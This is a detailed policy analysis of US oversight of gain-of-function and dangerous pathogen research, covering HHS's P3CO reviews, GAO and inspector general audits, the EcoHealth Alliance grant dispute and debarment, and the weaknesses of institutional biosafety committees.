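By September 2022 the group had reviewed three proposals, all involving influenza and all from NIAID. A fourth followed in 2024. The table draws on ASPR's *Research Reviews*, the department's public record of these cases.

| Year referred | Subject | Group's finding | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes | NIAID funded it on those terms |
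| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | Acceptable with changes | NIAID funded it on those terms until August 2020 |
| 2019 | Part of a network of influenza research centers | ePPP work not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded the rest until March 2021 |
| 2024 | Not public | ePPP work not acceptable as proposed | NIAID funded none of it |

The first two were the projects that had been waiting since the 2014 pause. The group decided that no safer method could answer the projects' questions equally well, but it asked for changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. NIAID released the money in 2019.

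The official accounts of the third project differ. ASPR records that the group found the ePPP work unacceptable as proposed and that NIAID recommended removing it. GAO reported in 2023 that the group found the project acceptable with additional safety measures, and that NIH funded it only after the scientists switched to methods that did not involve an ePPP. The accounts may describe the same decision, since a project can be unacceptable as proposed and acceptable with further precautions. But if GAO's version is right, NIH was stricter than the reviewers, while in ASPR's version it followed their advice. An outsider can't settle the question, because the department does not publish proposals for work it declined to fund.

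In either version, the review had real effects. None of the four projects went ahead exactly as the scientists had proposed it.

### An undefined trigger

GAO's main criticism in 2023 was of how research was referred for review. HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, and its review group had no power to examine a proposal that an agency had not referred. HHS therefore could not be sure it was seeing all the research it was supposed to review.

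Agencies could apply the phrase in very different ways. One expert told GAO that it could mean an ePPP was more likely than not to result, while other people might think the result had to be certain. If agency staff thought an experiment had a 20% chance of producing an ePPP, it would fail both tests, even though many people would want it reviewed. The framework pointed readers to examples in the NSABB's 2016 report, but GAO found that these mostly repeated the definition.

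Officials disagreed about whether this was a problem. HHS and CDC officials acknowledged that the wording was open to interpretation and said more clarity would help. NIH officials thought the criteria were well defined. But NIAID had written its own guidance on when to refer a proposal, which GAO took as a sign that NIAID staff needed more help. The guidance told staff to err on the side of inclusion. That was sensible, but it applied only to NIAID, which could change it without asking the department.

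The arrangement also made the review less independent. OSTP had encouraged agencies to put oversight in offices that did not report to the head of the unit proposing to fund the research. The HHS group met that standard because it was outside NIH, but the referral decision did not, at least for outside grants, because NIAID's committee belonged to the institute that wanted to fund the work. GAO did not list independence among the framework's shortcomings. It described NIH's internal committees as part of an independent review process, which seems to overstate their independence.

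For research in its own laboratories, NIH relied on the committee that already checked projects for dual-use research of concern (DURC). NIH's policy did not require this committee to look for ePPPs until NIH updated it in September 2022, during GAO's audit.

### The undisclosed reviewers

GAO also could not determine whether the members of the departmental group had the right expertise. HHS had published the fields the group should cover, but not the members' qualifications or the agencies they came from. Under the department's internal procedures, the chair selected the members and a senior official confirmed them. The procedures did not make clear how the department appointed the chair or for how long.

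The chair said that confidentiality protected the members' privacy and the integrity of the process. HHS officials told GAO that staff had faced threats to their personal safety because people believed they were involved in gain-of-function research. This is a strong reason for withholding names, but it doesn't explain why the department withheld the group's general makeup. HHS could have disclosed that much without exposing anyone. The chair told GAO that all the members were HHS officials with relevant expertise, and CDC confirmed that the Federal Select Agent Program had a seat.

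The department said just as little about how the group applied the eight criteria. HHS officials said they did not want to compromise scientists' intellectual property, and NIH said confidentiality allowed reviewers to speak candidly. GAO replied that NIH already publishes its rules for ordinary peer review, including how it selects reviewers and scores applications, while keeping individual discussions private.

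The NSABB was less worried about expertise. In the slides for its January 2023 draft report, it found that the group "appears to have the appropriate expertise" and that the process protected sensitive information and allowed open discussion (NSABB, 2023). But it agreed with GAO that the public needed to know more, and asked the department to publish a summary of the main reasons for each funding decision. Such a summary could have cleared up the conflicting accounts of the 2019 project.

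GAO made three recommendations in January 2023: define "reasonably anticipated", publish non-sensitive information about the reviewers and how they apply the criteria, and deal with the 60-day limit on waiving select agent rules in an emergency. HHS accepted the third. In its written reply, it neither agreed nor disagreed with the other two and said it would wait for the NSABB's advice.

The department carried out the third recommendation. GAO closed it after CDC documented the risk and asked for broader legal authority to exempt a listed agent during an outbreak. The two recommendations on the P3CO framework were still open in December 2025, almost three years after GAO made them.

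In January 2026 GAO extended its criticism to the department's reviews of risky pathogen research in general. It found that HHS agencies had reasonable written procedures for assessing risk, although it did not test whether staff followed them. Twice a year the agencies told the president's homeland security adviser how many DURC projects they supported, what the risks were, and what precautions the scientists had taken, but they did not publish this information.

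Officials gave GAO different views on whether to publish information about their reviews. FDA officials said nobody required them to publish it. ASPR and CDC officials supported releasing totals, such as how many pathogen proposals an agency had reviewed and how many it had turned down because of the risk. CDC officials cautioned that some details could be proprietary or raise security concerns. GAO recommended that HHS publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk, and the number of higher-risk projects. HHS again neither agreed nor disagreed, but it promised transparency once the White House had finished its new policy.

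### Who should have told NIH about the Boston experiments?

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed) about a lab-made hybrid of two variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. NIAID had funded related work by the team. Emily Erbelding, who directs the institute's division of microbiology and infectious diseases, said the university should have discussed the experiments with the agency beforehand. According to CIDRAP's *Lab-made SARS-CoV-2 study prompts gain-of-function questions*, a NIAID official said the original grant application had not precisely specified the work.

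In a statement added to *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* (2022), an article in its research magazine, The Brink, the university replied that it had no duty to tell NIAID about the experiments because it had paid for them itself and they involved no gain of function. It also said that its institutional biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the research.

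The first reason was harder to accept because the preprint acknowledged NIH support. Michael Lauer, NIH's deputy director for outside research, wrote to the university on October 20 to ask why the paper cited five NIH grants and how each related to the experiments (Lauer, 2022, *Preprint with Dr. Mohsan Saeed as corresponding author*). NIH tells scientists to cite a grant only if the work arose directly from it.

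The Brink's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories about NEIDL's COVID Work* gives the university's answer. Two of the grants had paid for shared instruments, and the scientists had been right to cite them. The other three had supported earlier studies that the team drew on. The university said that citing those three was a mistake and that it would ask the scientists to correct it.

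If that account is accurate, the university had a good case under the framework's wording, which covered proposed research that an HHS agency was considering for funding, because it had not asked NIH to fund these experiments. But that wording also made it easy for risky work to fall outside the framework. A laboratory could develop its methods and buy its equipment with federal money, then pay for the most sensitive experiment from another source.

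The university's second reason was weaker. It said the hybrid was less dangerous than the original strain of the virus, which was true in the study's mice. But the scientists learned this by doing the experiment, and review under the framework depended on what officials could reasonably anticipate beforehand. Whether the hybrid counted as more dangerous could also depend on which parent virus it was compared with, and the framework did not specify which to use. The hybrid was deadlier to the mice than Omicron, its other parent, which made them only mildly ill.

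Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that federal guidance was also vague about what scientists had to disclose after NIH had approved a proposal, and that officials did not usually apply it to experiments conceived later. The director of the Boston team, quoted in Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*, maintained that the team had not needed to notify NIAID but conceded that "it is a murky world."

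The other federal rules did not fill the gap. The Federal Select Agent Program covered hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 with the original SARS virus, but not hybrids of two SARS-CoV-2 strains. The DURC policies applied at universities like this one regardless of who paid, but only to 15 listed agents, which did not include SARS-CoV-2.

NIH said it was examining whether the research met the criteria for P3CO review, according to The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University's COVID-19 research*. NIH does not appear to have published an answer. Syra Madad, an epidemiologist on the NSABB, told the *Times* that the work seemed to meet the criteria. Jesse Bloom, a virologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center, did not think the experiment was especially risky, because the virus was already widespread in people and had evolved well beyond the variants in the study. Their views may be compatible,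 since a project can deserve a review and then pass it, as some scientists thought this one would have.

### Few risky proposals, or missed ones?

The department's group reviewed four projects in about seven years. One explanation is that scientists rarely proposed work to federal agencies that qualified for review. The definition was narrow, since a pathogen had to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. CDC told GAO in 2022 that it had received no requests to fund ePPP research, FDA said it had never funded any, and ASPR's policy is to reject any proposal that involves gain-of-function research. NIAID was the obvious place for such proposals, so it is unsurprising that every referral came from there. The 2014 pause had also affected only 21 projects, even though its definition included work on animal models that posed little danger to people.

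The framework may also have kept the number of referrals down. A scientist who expected a long review with an uncertain outcome might choose a safer experiment, or accept NIAID's option to remove the risky part. In those cases the framework would have worked without producing a referral. It might also have discouraged some valuable research. We can't tell from the count how often either happened.

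In some cases, however, experts thought an agency should have referred a project and it did not. The *Times* found that FDA scientists had done an experiment similar to the one in Boston. The agency said the framework did not apply because its scientists had "set out to understand how the virus works", not to make it more potent. Tom Inglesby, the biosecurity expert who had criticized the H5N1 studies, disagreed and said that any research that could be expected to enhance a potential pandemic pathogen needed review. The text of the framework supports him, because the trigger concerned the likely result of an experiment and did not mention the scientists' purpose. Almost no one sets out to make a pandemic virus for its own sake, so a test based on intentions would exempt nearly everything.

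Researchers at the University of Texas Medical Branch also used federal money for studies of altered coronaviruses. NIH reviewed their proposals but did not refer them, and it did not tell the *Times* why. Outside experts thought these studies were less risky than the Boston one because they mostly infected cells instead of animals. NIH also decided that the framework did not cover the EcoHealth Alliance's research on bat coronaviruses, which later became the subject of the best-known dispute of this kind.

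These cases show that people applied the trigger inconsistently, or at least without explaining their decisions, but not that the framework missed many dangerous experiments. Most of the cases involve coronaviruses, where part of the dispute was about the definition itself. NSABB's preliminary findings (2022) noted that a pathogen could pose a severe threat if it could spread uncontrollably, even if it didn't count as "likely highly virulent". COVID-19 kills a small proportion of the people it infects, yet it caused a devastating pandemic. If an agency read the definition literally and concluded that a coronavirus experiment fell outside it, the definition was more at fault than the agency.

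NIH told GAO that it supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents on the DURC list. That is how much work NIH had to sort through, but it is a poor basis for judging whether four referrals were too few. The list includes toxins, which cannot cause a pandemic, and many projects on dangerous pathogens do not try to enhance them.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Few proposals met the narrow definition, and agencies probably failed to refer some that a cautious reader would have sent. Nobody knows how many, because no outside body checked the proposals that NIH did not refer. Inglesby complained that nobody was responsible even for scanning published papers, so cases came to public attention through "random events". The department could have given a second panel a random sample of unreferred proposals and counted how often it disagreed with NIH. NIAID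 could also have published how many proposals its committee considered and how many scientists changed their plans to avoid a referral. All four projects that reached the department had to change or lost funding, so even a few missed referrals could have mattered.

### The NSABB's 2023 advice

HHS first asked the NSABB to evaluate its policies in January 2020. The pandemic interrupted the work, and the board got a new assignment in February 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. The board approved its report with minor modifications on January 27, 2023, according to Dev's *NSABB Recommends New Biosecurity Oversight Framework*. In March 2023, NIH announced in its *Statement on the Final Report of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* that the final version had gone to the health secretary.

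The draft contained 13 recommendations. The board wanted the department to review research on any pathogen if the resulting pathogen was likely to be at least moderately transmissible or moderately virulent, and also likely to pose a severe threat to public health, health systems or national security. This would have brought coronaviruses more clearly into the framework. It would also have made the reviewers' work harder, since "moderately" is as open to interpretation as "highly" and covers many more pathogens.

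The board also wanted to end the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. It reasoned that reviewers should consider what pathogen an experiment might produce, whatever its purpose or method. To avoid delaying vaccines in an emergency, it proposed an urgent review for work critical to public health or national security. An urgent review is better than a blanket exemption, provided it is quick.

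Several recommendations dealt with problems that the Boston dispute had exposed. The board wanted scientists and universities to have defined duties to identify ePPP research before and after an award, and a federal office to help them do so consistently. It proposed merging the DURC and P3CO reviews, which began at different times and gave institutions different duties. It also repeated its 2016 advice that equivalent oversight should cover all such research in the United States, regardless of who paid for it.

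For DURC, the board proposed dropping the list of 15 agents and reviewing any pathogen or toxin research that could produce one of the seven worrying effects. It noted that some institutions already reviewed all their pathogen research voluntarily, though this took more work. It did not recommend extending review to computer modeling, but asked scientists to watch for risks there.

However, the board kept the phrase that GAO had criticized nine days earlier. Its proposed definition used "reasonably anticipated" twice, once for the enhancement and once for the resulting pathogen. The board did ask for better guidance, which could have solved the problem. But without a clearer standard, a wider definition could have led to more disagreement about what to refer.

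People outside the board objected for opposite reasons. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023), which Inglesby directed, welcomed many of the changes but was "seriously concerned" that the draft left out several of its most important recommendations. Robert Garry, a virologist at Tulane University, had responded to the earlier draft by asking officials to tell scientists what paperwork they needed so that they could get on with their jobs. Richard Ebright, the Rutgers molecular biologist, thought no recommendation would achieve anything unless the government put the rules into regulations with the force of law. Ebright had a point about privately funded work, because the board could not extend a condition on federal grants to people who did not take them, but even with such a law, NIH program officers would still have had to decide what "reasonably anticipated" meant.

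### The 2024 policy

In May 2024 the White House issued a single policy to replace the separate DURC and P3CO rules, as the board had advised. According to GAO, it was meant to cover federally funded research on agents and toxins that, when enhanced, could threaten public health, agriculture, food security, the economy or national security. The P3CO framework had dealt only with pandemics in people. But like the framework, the new policy depended on federal funding, so it did not meet the board's request to also oversee private research.

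Agencies had a year to write their own instructions for applying the 2024 policy, but President Trump's May 2025 order came before it could take effect, and the July 2026 policy replaced it. NIH never put the 2024 policy into practice, so there is no record to show whether its broader scope would have led to more referrals.

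## Checking the work after approval: the EcoHealth Alliance grants

NIH funded the EcoHealth Alliance's research on bat coronaviruses without referring it for departmental ePPP review. It relied on a grant condition requiring EcoHealth to report any altered virus that grew more than a set amount. NIH later concluded that one experiment had exceeded that limit. But it learned of the result from a report that arrived almost two years late, and it never obtained the experiment's laboratory records.

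EcoHealth, a New York nonprofit, studied diseases that can pass from wildlife to people. It used part of its NIH money to pay partners abroad, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH has no direct relationship with such partners, known in grant rules as subrecipients, and expects the grantee to monitor their work.

The HHS Office of Inspector General examined these arrangements in a January 2023 audit, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*. The audit covered three NIH awards totaling about $8 million between fiscal years 2014 and 2021, of which $1.8 million went to eight subrecipients.

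The auditors examined how NIH and EcoHealth had managed the grants. They did not assess the scientific results, decide whether any of the work was gain-of-function research, or establish where COVID-19 came from. NIH told them it did not believe the disputed experiments were associated with the virus that causes COVID-19.

### A condition instead of a referral

In May 2016, during the first funding pause, NIAID staff read EcoHealth's annual progress report and thought the pause might cover some of the work. They gave EcoHealth 15 days to respond. EcoHealth answered that its altered viruses were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease. It also proposed that if any of the viruses grew beyond certain limits, it would stop the experiments and tell NIAID. In July NIAID decided that the pause did not apply, but required EcoHealth to follow a version of this proposal.

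This was a reasonable way to handle an uncertain prediction, since a condition can be tied to an experiment's results. But NIAID left the measuring to EcoHealth's partner and the reporting to EcoHealth, so NIAID would learn of a problem only if they reported it.

The requirement also changed from year to year. The table is based on HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), which explains why the department was barring EcoHealth from federal funding.

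| Date | Limit on growth | What EcoHealth had to do |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Ten times that of the parent strain | Stop the experiments and send the data to NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee |
| May 2017 | Left out of the award notice by mistake | Nothing stated in the notice |
| June 2018 | Ten times that of natural strains | Notify NIAID immediately; further work might need departmental review |
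| July 2019 | None, because NIAID thought the newly proposed work did not need one | Nothing stated in the notice |

The 2018 version no longer required EcoHealth to stop work. It also changed the comparison, which could change the result if the parent and natural strains grew differently.

NIAID reviewed the grant again in 2018, under the new P3CO framework, and again decided not to refer it. It did not refer the other two awards either. One of them funded research on emerging viruses in Southeast Asia. In April 2020 NIAID staff noticed a possible reference to ePPPs in the application and asked EcoHealth about it. Within a week they decided that the work did not qualify, though they noted that this might change. They added a condition requiring EcoHealth to stop work and report if it got certain results, but did not send the proposal to NIAID's own review committee.

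The auditors said they lacked the expertise to judge these decisions, but the Southeast Asia decision is hard to reconcile with NIAID's instruction to err on the side of inclusion. If staff were unsure enough to add a condition, they had good reason to ask for a second opinion. The inspector general recommended that NIH check whether staff were following the instruction. NIH agreed but cited the NSABB's review of the overall process, which did not check individual decisions.

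### The report that arrived two years late

EcoHealth's progress report for the fifth year of the coronavirus grant, which ended in May 2019, was due at the end of September 2019. EcoHealth started a draft in NIH's online system that July but did not submit it until August 3, 2021, 11 days after NIH asked for it. Department policy required NIH to follow up within 30 days of the missed deadline. The auditors found no evidence that it had done so.

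NIH had already renewed the grant in July 2019, before the report was due, so it dropped the growth limit without seeing the final year's results. In June and September 2020, it gave EcoHealth the other two awards covered by the audit, even though the report was still missing.

EcoHealth told the auditors that it had uploaded the report on time but that the renewal had locked it out of the system. It said that NIH staff had not returned its calls, and that it had assumed it was in compliance because NIH let the work continue and did not ask for the report. The auditors confirmed that EcoHealth had contacted NIH about the report in late July 2019, but found no evidence that it had mentioned a technical problem.

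NIH later examined the system's logs and, according to HHS, found that EcoHealth was never locked out and had used the system on 72 days before it finally submitted the report. HHS also cited an October 2021 email in which Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president and the lead scientist on the grant, wrote that "when it was re-funded, we assumed we didn't need to" file the report. NIH's silence may have encouraged that assumption, but the email does not support the claim about a lockout.

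### Which measure applied?

When NIH read the late report, it concluded that a virus in an experiment at the Wuhan institute had grown more than the limit allowed, and that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately. EcoHealth disputed both conclusions.

EcoHealth's scientific objection was that virologists normally measure growth by the amount of infectious virus, but the experiment had counted copies of viral genetic material, some of which could come from dead or incomplete viruses. EcoHealth added that the difference between the viruses appeared only early on, and that the experiment was too small to support firm conclusions.

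The objection has some merit, because the condition did not specify how or when to measure growth. But EcoHealth also said nobody had measured infectious virus in the experiment, so if its reading of the condition was correct, it could not have known whether the virus had exceeded the limit. A cautious grantee would have sent NIAID the ambiguous result and asked what to do.

EcoHealth also said it had already reported the same experiment in its previous progress report, in April 2018, and that NIH had raised no concerns when they discussed that report by phone in July. NIH noticed differences between the two descriptions and told the auditors it could not determine whether they concerned the same experiment. HHS later wrote that they more likely than not described different experiments.

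If EcoHealth was right, NIH had the result for more than three years without recognizing its importance. The experiment would also have taken place in the year NIAID accidentally left the condition out of the award notice, although HHS maintains that the condition still applied. This account would not fully clear EcoHealth, because the auditors agreed with NIH that an annual report does not count as immediate notice.

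EcoHealth replied that its award notice did not use the words "immediately notify" or set a deadline. The auditors pointed out that the June 2018 notice did require EcoHealth to notify officials immediately. But they found that NIH had never defined the process or timing it expected, and recommended that it do so. NIH promised to define them within 90 days of the audit's publication.

### Records held by the subrecipient

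Laboratory notebooks might have shown whether the two reports described the same experiment. In November 2021 NIH asked EcoHealth for the original notebooks and electronic files. EcoHealth had no copies and forwarded the request to the Wuhan institute. NIH asked again in January 2022, but by October 2024 it had still received none of the records.

The auditors found that EcoHealth staff had met Wuhan researchers in person at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019 and had traveled to the city at least once a year. But EcoHealth had not collected the original records during that period of cooperation.

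EcoHealth objected that NIH had made the request under extraordinary circumstances. In April 2020 NIH had ordered it to stop paying the institute, and political tension between the United States and China had since cut off communication between the scientists. The auditors accepted that these events limited what EcoHealth could do, but said it was still responsible for ensuring access. HHS was less sympathetic in 2025, citing congressional findings that EcoHealth had forwarded NIH's letter without explicitly asking for the notebooks itself.

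Official accounts differ on whether EcoHealth had a contractual right to the records. The auditors said its agreements with subrecipients allowed it to examine their records. NIH said in August 2022 that the Wuhan agreement lacked the required access clause. A better clause would have strengthened EcoHealth's position, but EcoHealth probably still would not have obtained the notebooks once the institute stopped responding.

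The timing may have mattered more. If NIH had received the progress report in September 2019, it could have asked for the records before the pandemic, when the institute was still cooperating and hoped for more grant money. By November 2021 the institute had stopped cooperating, and NIH no longer had funding to use as leverage.

The auditors also found weaknesses in the routine paperwork on subrecipients. Grantees must list most payments of $25,000 or more to subrecipients in a public federal database. EcoHealth had not done so for at least five years, and NIH apparently did not notice until July 2020. All 11 agreements that the auditors checked against the current rules lacked some required information.

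The auditors also found $89,171 in improper charges, which EcoHealth repaid while disputing some of them. EcoHealth said this meant it had complied with federal requirements 99% of the time, but it based that figure on the full $8 million in awards, and the auditors had checked only about $2.6 million in transactions.

### From termination to debarment

NIH first tried to end the coronavirus grant on April 24, 2020, while reviewing allegations that the Wuhan institute had released the virus behind the pandemic. NIH said the termination was "for convenience," which the auditors found was not a valid reason under federal rules. They also found that NIH had failed to tell EcoHealth about its right to appeal. In July NIH withdrew the termination and immediately suspended the grant, citing reports of biosafety problems at the institute. NIH ended the institute's part of the grant in August 2022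 because of the missing records and other violations.

The department then turned to a broader penalty, debarment, which makes an organization or person ineligible for most federal grants and contracts. A suspension has the same effect while officials decide whether to debar. HHS suspended the Wuhan institute on July 17, 2023, and debarred it for ten years on September 19, after it did not contest the case.

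HHS suspended EcoHealth on May 15, 2024, and notified Daszak of his own suspension on May 21 (HHS, 2024). EcoHealth said it disagreed "strongly" and would present evidence against each allegation, according to The Washington Times (2024). In January 2025, EcoHealth dismissed Daszak, promised an independent monitor and offered to give up research on genetically recombined viruses.

The official deciding the case thought these changes had come too late to be convincing. On January 17, 2025, HHS debarred EcoHealth and Daszak for five years, as the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) announced. Debarments normally last no more than three years. EcoHealth's ban runs through May 14, 2029, because the department counted its time under suspension toward the five years.

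The department based its decision mainly on EcoHealth's conduct as a grantee: the late report, the failure to give immediate notice, the lockout claim and the weak effort to get the notebooks. Republicans and Democrats on a House subcommittee had both criticized much of this conduct, which makes it harder to dismiss the decision as partisan. But the department penalized only EcoHealth and its partner, and the inspector general had also found serious failures at NIH. The penalty came more than four years after the missed deadline, too late to affect the experiment that had caused the concern.

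### What a notification condition needs

A condition like NIAID's can work only if someone independent measures whether a result has crossed the limit, the report arrives in time for the funder to act, and the funder can inspect the subrecipient's work. In this case, the Wuhan institute produced the measurements, EcoHealth interpreted them, and NIH could not see the original data.

NIH tightened some of its terms in August 2022, requiring EcoHealth to report on the coronavirus grant twice a year, provide copies of its subrecipient agreements, and inspect its partners' facilities every six months or have someone else inspect them. These requirements would have helped NIH notice a missing report sooner. But a dangerous result could still go unreported for months between reports, and EcoHealth would choose the inspectors. An inspector who answered to NIH, or to a body outside it, would be a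 stronger check.

A criminal case gives another reason to place some of this checking outside the funding agency. In August 2026 David Morens, a former senior adviser at NIAID, pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the US government. According to ABC News' *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records* (2026), prosecutors alleged that he had concealed or destroyed records of discussions about research grants, including an effort to revive a coronavirus grant. NIAID was responsible for overseeing such grants, though the reported charge did not concern the growth limit or the late report.

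Better wording would also help. A condition could name the measurement, the comparison strain and when to make the comparison, and require scientists to pause and report if the result was ambiguous. It could set a deadline in hours, as the July 2026 policy does for suspected DGOF research. The funder could automatically withhold the next payment if a routine report was late.

Subrecipients could send the funder copies of their original records as the work proceeds. If a laboratory refused, NIH would find out while it could still stop payments, instead of asking for several years of notebooks after a dispute had begun. Some foreign laboratories might reject these terms, and American scientists could lose access to places where new viruses are likely to emerge. A funder would then have to decide whether the research was valuable enough to support without being able to check it.

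## Review inside the institution: biosafety committees and what audits of them found

NIH has far more access to American universities than it had to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but there too it leaves most of the checking to the institution. Each university's institutional biosafety committee (IBC) does this work, and its members are mostly colleagues of the scientists they review. Since 2002, academics, activists and reporters have examined these committees through surveys, records requests and accident reports. They found many problems in the paperwork but learned much less about how good the committees' decisions were.

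### Members, duties and a conflict of interest

An IBC must have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution, according to NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009). The outside members represent the surrounding community, but many are scientists or biosafety professionals themselves, as the science magazine Undark found in *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022).

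At an institution with NIH funding, scientists generally need the committee's approval before they alter an organism's DNA. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who joined Virginia Tech's IBC in 2007 and later chaired it, described the process to Undark. Each application was 50 to 100 pages long. He assigned it to members who knew the field, or to an outside expert if nobody at the university did. The committee then considered the scientist's experience, training and laboratory space, and decided whether the experiment would be safe for the staff and the community.

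The institution must also report accidents. The general deadline is 30 days, but it must notify NIH immediately of an "overt exposure" at biosafety level 2, and of even a "potential exposure" at levels 3 and 4, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. These terms matter because the institution decides whether an exposure took place.

If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end its funding for recombinant DNA research. It can also require NIH's advance approval for every such project there, as NIH's *rDNA Compliance Reminder* warned.

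The committees are based inside institutions because scientists wanted to govern themselves. In 1975, researchers who worried about new techniques for combining DNA met at Asilomar, California, and drew up the principles behind the *NIH Guidelines*. Most of the participants were senior scientists. When Senator Edward Kennedy proposed an independent commission to regulate genetic engineering, major scientific organizations campaigned against his bill and defeated it.

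People saw the conflict of interest from the start. In 1976 David Clem, a city councilmember in Cambridge, Massachusetts, complained that NIH had a vested interest in the research it was supposed to regulate. A university has a similar interest, since it gets the grant only if its own committee lets the work proceed. The institutional review entities in the July 2026 policy and safety teams inside AI companies have the same problem. Individual committee members can also have conflicts. Adelman needed the approval of senior professors to get tenure while he chaired a committee that sometimes had to tell senior professors their work was not good enough.

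### The Sunshine Project's requests for minutes

In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a small bioweapons watchdog group, faxed 390 IBCs to request their minutes. The *Guidelines* require institutions to give minutes to anyone who asks for them. Many universities refused, and some did not seem to have a working committee. Hammond told Undark that Utah State University, a center of research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

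*Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*, an article in the UCSD Guardian, a student newspaper, gives a larger number of committees, 439. It reports that the Sunshine Project, an advocacy group with a strong view of the subject, judged fewer than 5% of them "adequate" in their openness to the public. Universities and NIH officials replied that many institutions had misunderstood the broadly written rules, according to *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), an article reposted by GMWatch. NIH had already sent the committees a memo about minutes in May 2004, after "a number of queries" (Patterson, 2004, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*). Confusion about the rules could explain sketchy minutes or a refusal to share them, but it does little to excuse committees that never met.

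Hammond tried a more demanding test in 2006. He wrote to every registered IBC, gave them about six weeks to answer, and planned to file a complaint with NIH against any that did not, according to The Sunshine Project (2006). From the replies he picked out 100 institutions with laboratories at biosafety level 3 or higher. He then compared three years of their minutes with public databases of federal grants, to see whether each committee had reviewed the grants that seemed to need such a laboratory. Hammond (2007), in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, gave Congress these results:

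| Grants with a matching review in the minutes | Institutions |
|---|---|
| All | 2 |
| At least half, but not all | 11 |
| Some, but less than half | 28 |
| None | 27 |
| No relevant grants found | 32 |

Hammond concluded that nobody could fully verify local oversight at 98% of the institutions. That figure includes the 32 that had no grants to check. Without them it is 97%, since only two of the other 68 had a complete match.

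A missing match does not prove that a committee skipped a review. By Hammond's count, 73% of the institutions did not routinely name the organism in their minutes, so a committee could have discussed a project without the minutes identifying it. Of the same 100 institutions, 33 had committees that reviewed only recombinant DNA work. NIH preferred committees to review other hazardous research too, but the *Guidelines* did not require it, so a grant to study an unmodified pathogen might never have come before those committees. Hammond did establish that an outsider could not use the minutes to find out whether anyone had reviewed the work, although public access to minutes was supposed to make that possible.

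### Surveys and site visits

Undark describes three academic surveys of hundreds of IBCs, from 2002, 2007 and 2010. Many of the committees that responded were not training their members, and many approved some research without involving the full committee, both of which broke NIH's rules. In 2010 nearly 30 institutions admitted that they had no formal process for making sure the relevant experiments reached the committee. The surveys may understate the problems, because committees that barely functioned were probably less likely to respond.

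At Stanford in 2008, Margaret Race, an ecologist who worked with Hammond on his data, presented survey findings from hundreds of institutions. The announcement of her talk, CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2008), called for "immediate improvement or replacement of the IBC system."

NIH responded to problems like these with a program of site visits. Its guide for institutions describes the visits as a way to make people more aware of the rules and learn what difficulties they faced, which is closer to advice than to an audit. NIH does not appear to have published overall findings, so there is no official count to compare with Hammond's.

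In one case, around 2007, NIH decided that Virginia Tech's committee was not working properly and made its members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Adelman said the scientists there had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping" and took some time to adapt.

NIH did not keep looking for such cases. Jessica Tucker, a senior official in its Office of Science Policy, told Undark in 2022 that the agency worked with institutions on problems as they arose but did not audit the committees, "because that isn't really our role as a funder." If so, a weak committee could go unnoticed until someone complained or had an accident.

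### The infections that Texas A&M did not report

In February 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught *Brucella*, a bacterium on the select agent list, while cleaning equipment. She was an experienced tuberculosis researcher but was neither trained nor authorized to work with *Brucella*. She fell ill more than six weeks later, and her doctor at first thought she had flu. A state laboratory confirmed the *Brucella* infection in April.

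Federal rules required the university to tell the CDC immediately. It told the agency a year later, in April 2007, according to the Sunshine Project's account in CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*. The university also failed to report that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

Two outside checks had failed to uncover the problem. GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007) reports that the CDC carried out a routine inspection 13 days after the *Brucella* accident, when nobody yet knew about the infection. At a meeting in November 2006, GAO's auditors asked officials who knew about the infection whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent, and the officials did not mention any of the incidents.

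Hammond uncovered them through freedom of information requests. On June 30, 2007, the CDC ordered the university to stop all its work with select agents, and in July it sent a team of 18 investigators. They found experiments the CDC had not approved, three missing vials, and at least seven cases in which unapproved people had access to select agents, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007).

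University officials said they had thought they needed to report only confirmed illnesses, not every exposure. That might explain their silence about Q fever but not about *Brucella*, since a state laboratory had confirmed that illness.

GAO also gave more general reasons why institutions keep quiet about accidents. An accident brings bad publicity and may lead a funder to suspend the research, and people tend to blame the infected worker. GAO suggested borrowing from aviation, where investigators study mistakes without attributing them to any one person. Training was also a problem. The university's biosafety officer told GAO that he was an industrial hygienist with no biosafety training who had taken on the job as an extra duty when his predecessor retired.

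In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest fine for breaking the select agent rules. The rules allowed $500,000 per violation, and a spokesman for the inspector general counted more than a dozen, so the fine could have exceeded $6 million. Hammond doubted that the fine would deter other universities and thought the publicity was the heavier penalty, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008).

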